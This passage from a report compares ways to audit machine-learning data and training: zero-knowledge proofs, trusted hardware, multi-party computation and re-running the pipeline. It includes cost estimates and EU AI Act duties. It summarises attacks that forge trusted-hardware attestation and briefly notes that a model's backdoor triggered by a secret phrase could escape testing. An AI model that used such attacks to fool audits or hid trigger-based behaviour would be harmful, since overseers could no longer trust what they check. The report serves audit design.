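zkLLMPoT's name stands for a "proof of training", but the training data and the training procedure are outside the statement it proves. A company could copy a competitor's model, commit to it and pass. It could also train on pirated books, or skip a filter it had promised to use, and the proof would verify as long as the loss fell within the range. Liang and colleagues compare their times with Kaizen's and call their method more efficient, but Kaizen proves that the model learned from committed data, which is a different and much more expensive claim.

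The auditor can still look for indirect evidence about the data. An unusually low loss on a book suggests that the model was trained on it. Loss is weak evidence either way, because a model can have a low loss on a famous speech that many other texts quote, and a book that appeared only once in the corpus may have no detectable effect. The auditor would also miss hidden behavior that depends on a secret phrase unless the tests happened to include that phrase.

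One 512-token passage is a small test. Proving a thousand passages at 50 seconds each would take about 14 hours, which is feasible. But the trainer sees all the passages, so the auditor needs new ones for the next version of the model.

### What proving a language model's output costs now

The proof in zkLLMPoT covers a single pass through the model, so its cost can be compared with that of systems built to prove inference. Dividing the time by the number of parameters and tokens gives a rough common measure:

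| System | Parameters | Tokens | Proving time | Picoseconds per parameter per token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| zkLLM (2024) | 13 billion | 2,048 | 803 s | 30 |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | 1.1–1.5 billion | 512 | 41–59 s | 55–94 |
| zkLLMPoT (2026) | 13 billion | 512 | 131 s | 20 |
| Sable (2026) | 32.5 billion | 4,096 | 92.5 s | 0.7 |

zkLLMPoT is close to zkLLM because it reuses zkLLM's code for arithmetic on graphics processors. Sable is almost 30 times cheaper by this measure than the larger zkLLMPoT model. Newer hardware and longer inputs may explain part of that. The lack of secrecy in Sable's proofs probably explains little, since FlashProve hides the weights at a similar rate.

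### The lender's bill

The lender's model is tiny by comparison, so the lender could afford to prove every stage. Suppose the lender trained a logistic regression with 23 features on 30,000 older applications and now tests it on the 1,000 recent ones. Suppose also that each application is 2 kB and includes one separately signed payslip, and that a machine costs $2.50 an hour.

| Stage | Basis for the estimate | Time | Cost |
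|---|---|---|---|
| Payslip signatures | 31,000 at 4.1 s each in RISC Zero | 35 hours | $88 |
| Hashing, parsing, filling blanks and rescaling | 2.5 billion zkVM cycles at SP1 Turbo's speed | 12 minutes | Under $1 |
| Link to the training proof | SHA-256 of a 2.9 MB table inside a circuit | 52 minutes | $2 |
| Training | Sharma's extrapolation for 100 steps | 10 hours | $25 |
| Scoring | 1,000 applicants at 0.6 s each | 10 minutes | Under $1 |
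| Approval gap | A grouped count, at PoneglyphDB's time for 60,000 rows | 3 minutes | Under $1 |
| Total | | 47 hours | About $117 |

Proving the signatures takes three quarters of the time. If payroll companies signed their records in 100 batches, the lender could prove the signatures in about ten minutes, and the total would fall to between 11 and 12 hours. Training would then take the largest share. The lender could also merge the last two rows and publish only the gap, as South and colleagues do with benchmark scores.

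The estimate combines systems and machines that nobody has run together, and its figure for the link to the training proof assumes that the time for SHA-256 grows in proportion to the data. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, the machines would cost less than a few days of a financial auditor's time. The engineers who write the linking proofs and the reviewers who look for missing equations would probably cost more than the machines. None of these rows covers applicants who never entered the table.

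### The same audit for a language model

Suppose a company trains a model with 32.5 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens (about 40 terabytes of text) and filters the text with a one-billion-parameter classifier. The rental price is again $2.50 an hour.

| Stage | Basis for the estimate | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Source of the text | Few web pages carry signatures | No estimate |
| Hashing and parsing | 3 hours per gigabyte with SP1 Turbo | $300,000 |
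| Exact duplicates | 2.4 billion document hashes at TruthTable's speed | $100 |
| Filtering | 0.5 to 5 picoseconds per parameter per token | $3.5–35 million |
| Tokenization | A zkVM, assuming 100 cycles per byte | $800,000 |
| Training | Three times the cost of proving one pass over the text | $340 million to $13 billion |
| Testing the finished model | 1,000 passages at Sable's 6.4 cents each | $64 |

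A training step takes roughly three times as much arithmetic as running the model, because it also passes errors back through the network to adjust the weights. The lower estimate for training uses 0.5 picoseconds per parameter per token, about the best rate for proving inference, and the higher estimate uses zkLLMPoT's rate of 20 picoseconds. Both estimates are probably too low, because no published proof of training comes near either rate. Kaizen, for example, took 15 minutes to prove one step for a network 3,000 times smaller.

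Even at the lower figure, 10,000 graphics processors would need a year and a half to produce the proof. If each processor sustains 400 trillion operations a second, the training itself might cost $3.4 million, about a hundredth of the cost of proving it. Testing the finished model costs the least of the items in the table, which explains the appeal of zkLLMPoT's approach.

Proving only a random sample of documents would cut the cost in most of the other rows to a few thousand dollars or less, because the company could hash the whole corpus with ordinary software.

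Sampling could also help with training if somebody built a fast enough prover. With 4 million tokens per step, the run has 2.5 million steps, and proving one would cost about $135 at the lower rate. Proving a random sample of 459 steps would cost $62,000 and have a 99% chance of catching a company that broke the rules in 1% of all steps. The company would have to commit to the weights after every step and either store them all, which would take about 160 petabytes, or be able to recompute them exactly. A company that used pirated text in only 1,000 steps, enough for about 40,000 books, would have an 83% chance of avoiding detection.

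## When should a regulator ask for a proof?

A regulator, unlike a customer or a journalist, can often demand to see the data. Article 74 of the EU's AI Act gives national authorities full access to the training, validation and testing data of high-risk AI systems where they need it for their work. A regulator should therefore ask for a proof only if it achieves something that neither access to the data nor a less demanding technical method would.

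### An inspector with full access

An inspector who reads the lender's database can follow up on anything odd. If group A has 500 applicants and group B has 375, the inspector can ask the staff why, read one branch's emails, and find the script that deletes incomplete rows. A proof covers only the question in F, so the inspector would learn of the 375 only if somebody had asked for that count.

The drawback is that everyone else has to trust the inspector. The regulator also needs staff who understand the lender's code, and its copy of the applications adds to the risk of a leak. Waiwitlikhit and colleagues argue that companies and outsiders rarely find a third party that both trust. That is mainly a problem for private audits, because a regulator doesn't need the company's consent.

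### Running the pipeline again

The lender can also hand over its raw data, salts, program and random seeds, so that the regulator can run the program and check that the result leads to the same C1. This takes seconds for 1,000 applications. Even for the large language model in the previous section, repeating the training would cost about $3.4 million, while proving it would cost at least $340 million.

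A careful regulator would write its own program from the lender's declared rule. If the lender's script reads an income of "48.000" as 48, rerunning or proving the same script repeats the mistake. An independent program would probably read 48,000, and the two tables would differ.

Training is harder to repeat exactly because, unlike filters, joins and counts, it relies on floating-point addition, whose result can depend on the order of the numbers. Suppose a computer keeps four digits. Adding 0.4 to 1,000 gives 1,000.4, which rounds to 1,000, and adding another 0.4 gives 1,000 again. But adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 1,000.8 rounds to 1,001. Graphics processors split long sums among many units and may combine the parts in a different order each time, so faithfully repeating the training can produce slightly different weights and a completely different hash. The regulator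 then has to decide how large a difference to accept, unless the company trained with software that fixes the order.

Like a proof, a second run starts from the table that the lender supplies, so it can't reveal the 125 missing applicants.

### Computing with data that nobody sees in full

Secure multi-party computation lets several organizations calculate a joint result without showing each other their data. Suppose three lenders made 20, 35 and 12 loans to group B in one town, and want to report the total while keeping their own numbers secret. Each lender splits its number into three random shares that add up to it modulo 100, and sends one share to each of three computers.

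| | Computer 1 | Computer 2 | Computer 3 | Sum modulo 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lender 1 | 71 | 14 | 35 | 20 |
| Lender 2 | 50 | 9 | 76 | 35 |
| Lender 3 | 3 | 88 | 21 | 12 |
| Total | 24 | 11 | 32 | 67 |

Each computer adds up its column and publishes the total. The three totals give 67, the correct sum. All three computers would have to collude to recover one lender's number.

The computers can add hidden numbers easily, but they have to exchange messages whenever they multiply or compare them. Scaramuzza and colleagues cite 30 seconds and gigabytes of traffic to run one image through the network ResNet-50, and 22 seconds to produce one token with a 7-billion-parameter language model. The image system relies on every participant following the protocol, and an auditor can't assume that the company under audit will do so. Protecting against cheating takes far more traffic. The participants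 also have to be online at the same time, and the computation doesn't normally produce a file that a court could check later.

The method suits data that belong to several organizations. For example, the lender and the credit bureau could count how many people appear on both of their lists without either seeing the other's customers. The lender would also have to show that the list it entered matches C0. Otherwise, it could use one list for this comparison and another for the audit.

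### How trusted hardware vouches for a program

A trusted execution environment is an isolated part of a processor that encrypts a program's memory and signs a statement of which program it ran. Checking such a statement is called attestation. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, designed a system for auditing AI models this way. Applied to the lender, it would work as follows:

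1. The lender starts the audit program in the isolated environment, and the hardware records a hash of the program, known as the measurement.
2. The program creates a new pair of keys. The hardware signs the measurement and the public key, using a secret key that can't be read out of the chip in normal operation.
3. The auditor compares the measurement with that of the published program, and checks the signature with the manufacturer's public key.
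4. The lender encrypts its data and model so that only this program can read them. The auditor can add secret test records in the same way.
5. The program runs the audit. The hardware signs a final statement that links the program, the hashes of the inputs and the result, and the parties post it to a public log.

The final statement has the same form as a proven audit claim, namely that this result is F applied to the data with this hash. But anyone who relies on it has to trust the chip and its manufacturer.

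Hardware has a clear advantage over a proof when the auditor's test records must stay secret. A prover has to know the whole witness, so a company that proves its model's results on those records has to see them. In step 4, both sides keep their data secret from each other, so the company can't prepare its next model for the test. The hardware can also run ordinary Python, a SQL engine and floating-point arithmetic without anyone rewriting them as equations.

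Schnabl and colleagues tested a version of the language model Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, using Amazon's Nitro Enclaves and three standard benchmarks:

| Setup | Tokens per second | Cost of 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated environment, 4 processor cores | 1.84 | $5.80 |
| No isolation, 4 processor cores | 2.04 | $2.61 |
| Graphics processor | 202 | $0.12 |

The isolated version cost 2.2 times as much as ordinary processors, according to the paper's introduction, and 48 times as much as the graphics processor, by the prices in the table. The introduction gives 21.7 times for graphics processors, but that figure compares them with an ordinary processor without isolation. The researchers expect an overhead of about 5 times with graphics processors that support isolation. Because of the memory limit, they also had to compress the model, which scored 51.4% on a general knowledge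 test, compared with 58.9% uncompressed.

Data preparation often runs on ordinary processors, so the 2.2 figure is probably the better guide for the lender. Isolation slowed the model by only a tenth, and most of the extra cost came from renting a larger machine.

Scaramuzza and colleagues cite overheads of 1.05 to 2.13 times for image networks in SGX, an older Intel technology, but proving one prediction of their small logistic regression took about 130,000 times as long as making it. Intel plans to phase out SGX in favor of TDX, which protects whole virtual machines, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel to phase out SGX after Xeon Diamond Rapids*.

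### Attacks on the hardware since October 2025

Cloud customers use this hardware to protect their data from the machine's operator. In an audit, the operator may be the one cheating. If the lender runs the audit on its own server, it can attack the machine unobserved for as long as it likes.

In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech and Purdue published *TEE.fail*, an attack in which a device inside the server monitors the traffic between processor and memory. The attack can reveal secret signing keys even though the traffic is encrypted. According to SecurityWeek, it also breaks attestation for Nvidia's graphics processors. The Hacker News (2025) reported no evidence that anybody had used the attack in practice, and said that software countermeasures would probably be expensive.

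AMD and Intel declined to treat this as a flaw in their products. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) states that the company plans no countermeasures because physical attacks are outside the scope of its protection. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) takes the same position on scope. This is reasonable for a guarded data center, but it means that neither company vouches for a machine whose owner is dishonest.

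Later attacks could tamper with data as well as read it. *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) describes a device, built from $159 of parts, that makes a server keep using old data in place of new. Installing it takes a few minutes, and the attacker must also control the server's software. On Intel's TDX, the attacker can then make a program of their choice pass attestation as an approved one. The lender could run a script that deletes 125 applicants while the hardware certified that the lender had run the declared script. The device also works against AMD's equivalent, SEV-SNP. *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that this is the first attack to break the integrity of an up-to-date TDX system.

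Physical security alone isn't enough either. *Mior* (2026) describes a software-only attack on SEV-SNP. It lets whoever controls the program that manages the server's virtual machines read and change protected memory or forge attestation reports.

The connection to the machine is another weak point. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden, who tested seven ways of tying an attestation to a secure connection. None stopped an attacker from diverting the connection, so an auditor could check a genuine machine and then send secret test records to a compromised one.

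Schnabl and colleagues relied on memory encryption to protect their design against physical attackers. The attacks undermine that protection on the Intel and AMD hardware that they say could also run the design. Their prototype used Nitro, which none of the three attacks on the chips targeted.

A regulator can reduce the risk by choosing who operates the machine. Intel says that platform owners can show during attestation which machines they control and physically protect. The audit could run at a named cloud company, where the lender has no access to the server or the software that manages it. This relies on the cloud company not helping the lender cheat. The regulator should also accept only statements that were recorded in a public log at the time of the audit, because someone who later steals a signing key could produce false statements about past audits.

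### Combining hardware and proofs

Hardware can do the bulk of the work while proofs cover the parts that matter most. Suppose the lender has a 1 GB file of 500,000 applications, which a zkVM would need about three hours to hash and parse:

1. The preparation program runs in trusted hardware. It checks the raw file against C0, prepares every row, and outputs C1 with a signed statement.
2. The auditor picks 459 random rows of the raw file. The lender proves in a zkVM that the declared rule turns each into its counterpart in C1.
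3. The lender proves the approval gap with an ordinary query proof that starts from C1.

The second step guards against a forged statement. If the lender had altered or dropped 1% of the rows, the sample of 459 rows would have a 99% chance of revealing it. If C0 and C1 are Merkle roots, proving those rows takes perhaps 20 seconds plus some fixed time. The lender should separately prove the average income used to fill the blanks, since a sample can't check it.

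The lender can also run the prover in a trusted execution environment, using the hardware for secrecy and the proof for correctness. This helps if it rents a cloud machine to generate its proofs, because it has to give that machine its private data. Someone who breaks the hardware could read the applications, but still couldn't make a false result verify.

Schnabl and colleagues suggest repeating an audit on hardware from several manufacturers, so people can choose which statement to trust. However, any one of those systems can then leak the data if it is broken.

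### What the law requires

The AI Act classifies credit scoring of individuals as high-risk. Article 10 requires the training, validation and testing data of such systems to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for their purpose. Providers must also have suitable practices for collecting data, preparing them (for example, by labeling and cleaning) and examining them for possible biases. Article 11 and Annex IV require the technical documentation to explain where the data came from and how the provider selected and cleaned them.

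These duties cover most of the stages at which the lender could lose its 125 applicants, but they require the lender to describe and justify its choices, not to prove a computation. No function F can decide whether data are "sufficiently representative", so a proof can only supply numbers for somebody to judge.

The duties don't apply yet because Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 postponed them in July 2026 (Abreu Advogados, *Digital Omnibus Regulation on AI*, 2026). The Council of the European Union (2026) attributes the delay to late standards and the late creation of national authorities.

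| High-risk systems | Rules on data and documentation apply from |
|---|---|
| Listed uses, such as credit scoring | December 2, 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety laws, such as medical devices | August 2, 2028 |
| Older systems meant for public authorities | August 2, 2030 |

Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) also explains that a credit model on the market before December 2, 2027 stays exempt unless its design changes significantly. A lender that relies on this exemption could register a commitment to its model and preparation program before the deadline. If both still match the commitment years later, the lender can show without a zero-knowledge proof that it has changed neither. If they don't match, someone has to judge whether the change was significant.

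For a bank's credit model, the inspector will normally be the national financial supervisor. Article 74 allows authorities to access the data remotely, but they can get the source code only if they need it to assess compliance and have exhausted the tests and checks based on the company's data and documentation, or found them insufficient. The EU's AI Office has the same role for systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and the July amendments clarified its powers to inspect remotely and on site.

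A new Article 4a, which matters more for proofs, lets providers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, to detect and correct bias if no other data will do. Among other conditions, the provider must not let other parties receive or access the sensitive data, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends. Supervisors can probably still see the data under their Article 74 powers, but an outside auditor probably can't. A lender could instead prove the size of the gap between ethnic groups without sharing any records. It would have to do so before deleting the data, because afterwards neither the lender nor an inspector could recalculate the gap.

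New York City's Local Law 144 requires employers who use automated hiring tools to have an independent auditor test them for bias every year. Employers must publish the number of applicants in each group and each group's selection rate divided by the highest group's rate, which is the same ratio used to measure disparate impact. From January 2026, California's AB 2013 requires developers of generative AI to publish a summary of their training data, including whether they cleaned or modified the data. The AI Act also requires a public summary of the training content for general-purpose models.

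None of these laws mentions zero-knowledge proofs. No regulator appears to demand proofs about a model's data or to have promised to accept them in place of access. A company can still submit a proof as supporting evidence.

### Standards for proofs and attestation

A regulator that wanted to accept proofs would first have to decide which ones. International bodies such as ISO standardized digital signatures long ago, but in 2025 Balan and colleagues found no widely adopted standard for zero-knowledge proofs. They found drafts at the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets internet standards, and an initiative called ZKProof that supports standardization. They knew of no general standard for distributing proofs, and pointed out the technology changes too quickly to standardize easily. For attestation, an IETF working group is adding formal verification to its standards, according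 to SC Media.

This gap matters in the EU, where companies can demonstrate compliance by following harmonized technical standards. The July amendments require the Commission to request standards that cover the AI Act and existing product laws together. A lender can't expect a proof to count toward compliance until a standard or a regulator specifies what the proof must cover.

### The dispute over proofs

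Waiwitlikhit and colleagues make the strongest claim for proofs. They say anyone can check a company's answer without trusting a third party or seeing the company's secrets. Balan and colleagues expect that regulators could check proofs across the whole pipeline. Scaramuzza and colleagues, who are more cautious, say a regulator must instead trust the cryptography and the link between the proof and the audited files. They recommend proofs for individual audits on request, and sampling or trusted hardware for a constant stream of decisions.

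Secrecy is a weaker reason to ask for a proof when the verifier is a regulator, because regulators already have legal access and a duty of confidentiality. It is a stronger reason when the verifiers are applicants, rightsholders, journalists or foreign authorities, who have no such access. The case for a proof therefore depends mostly on who else needs to check the result.

Cost is a stronger objection to proofs of large computations than to proofs of small ones. Schnabl and colleagues describe proofs of inference as orders of magnitude slower than their method. A large multiple of a tiny computation is still small, as in the lender's audit, where the machines would cost about $117. But the expense remains a problem for a company that trains a language model on trillions of tokens.

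ZKAUDIT also reveals the model's architecture. This hardly matters for a logistic regression, but an AI company may consider its architecture a trade secret. A private check by the regulator would keep it secret, but would prevent public checking, which is the main reason for using a proof.

Another objection is that proofs limit what a regulator can investigate. ZKAUDIT accepts new audit functions after the lender commits to its data, but if the lender left the loan officers' notes out of C0, no later question can cover them. The lender also has to produce every answer itself, whereas an inspector with a copy of the database can try ten questions in an afternoon without telling the lender what they are.

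The most serious worry is that a narrow proof will replace a wider inspection. In the EU, a company that has proved its approval gap could argue under Article 74 that the supervisor's checks were sufficient and that the supervisor therefore has no right to the source code. Scaramuzza and colleagues intend proofs to be only one piece of the evidence an auditor considers. A regulator could make this explicit by stating that a proof never limits its access. Proofs might then help inspectors, who could spend less time on the arithmetic and more on looking for missing applicants.

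Advocates also value proofs because a court can check them years after the company has deleted its data. How long a proof remains reliable depends on the proof system. Scaramuzza and colleagues accepted elliptic curves in their example because they expected the audit to matter for only 5 to 10 years and thought quantum computers would take longer than that to become a threat. The weaknesses announced in December 2026 make that choice look riskier. The AI Act requires providers to keep their documentation for ten years after a system goes on the market, so a proof that belongs in that documentation should use hashes instead of elliptic curves.

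### Which method fits which audit?

| Method | Who sees the private data | What the result depends on | When it fits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspection | The inspector | The inspector's skill and honesty | The regulator has access and doesn't yet know what to ask |
| Running it again | Whoever repeats the work | Exact repeatability | The regulator may hold the data and the steps give the same result each time |
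| Multi-party computation | Nobody sees all of them | Participants who don't collude | Several organizations hold parts of the data |
| Trusted hardware | Nobody, if the hardware holds | The manufacturer and the machine's operator | The data are large or the tests must stay secret, and an independent party guards the machine |
| Proof | The company | The proof system and its code | People without access must check the result, or the data can't leave the company |

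In the lender's case, the supervisor should first inspect C0 by comparing it with branch records and the credit bureau's count. If the supervisor only wants the gap for its own files, it can then calculate the gap directly. If the lender wants to publish the figure, or an applicant may later challenge it in court, the supervisor should ask for a proof that starts from the inspected C0.

For a language model trained on trillions of tokens, the AI Office could have the company repeat randomly chosen parts of the data preparation on a machine that the company doesn't control, and the office could itself inspect the sources of the text. It could reserve proofs for narrow questions that outsiders care about, such as whether the committed corpus contains a particular book.
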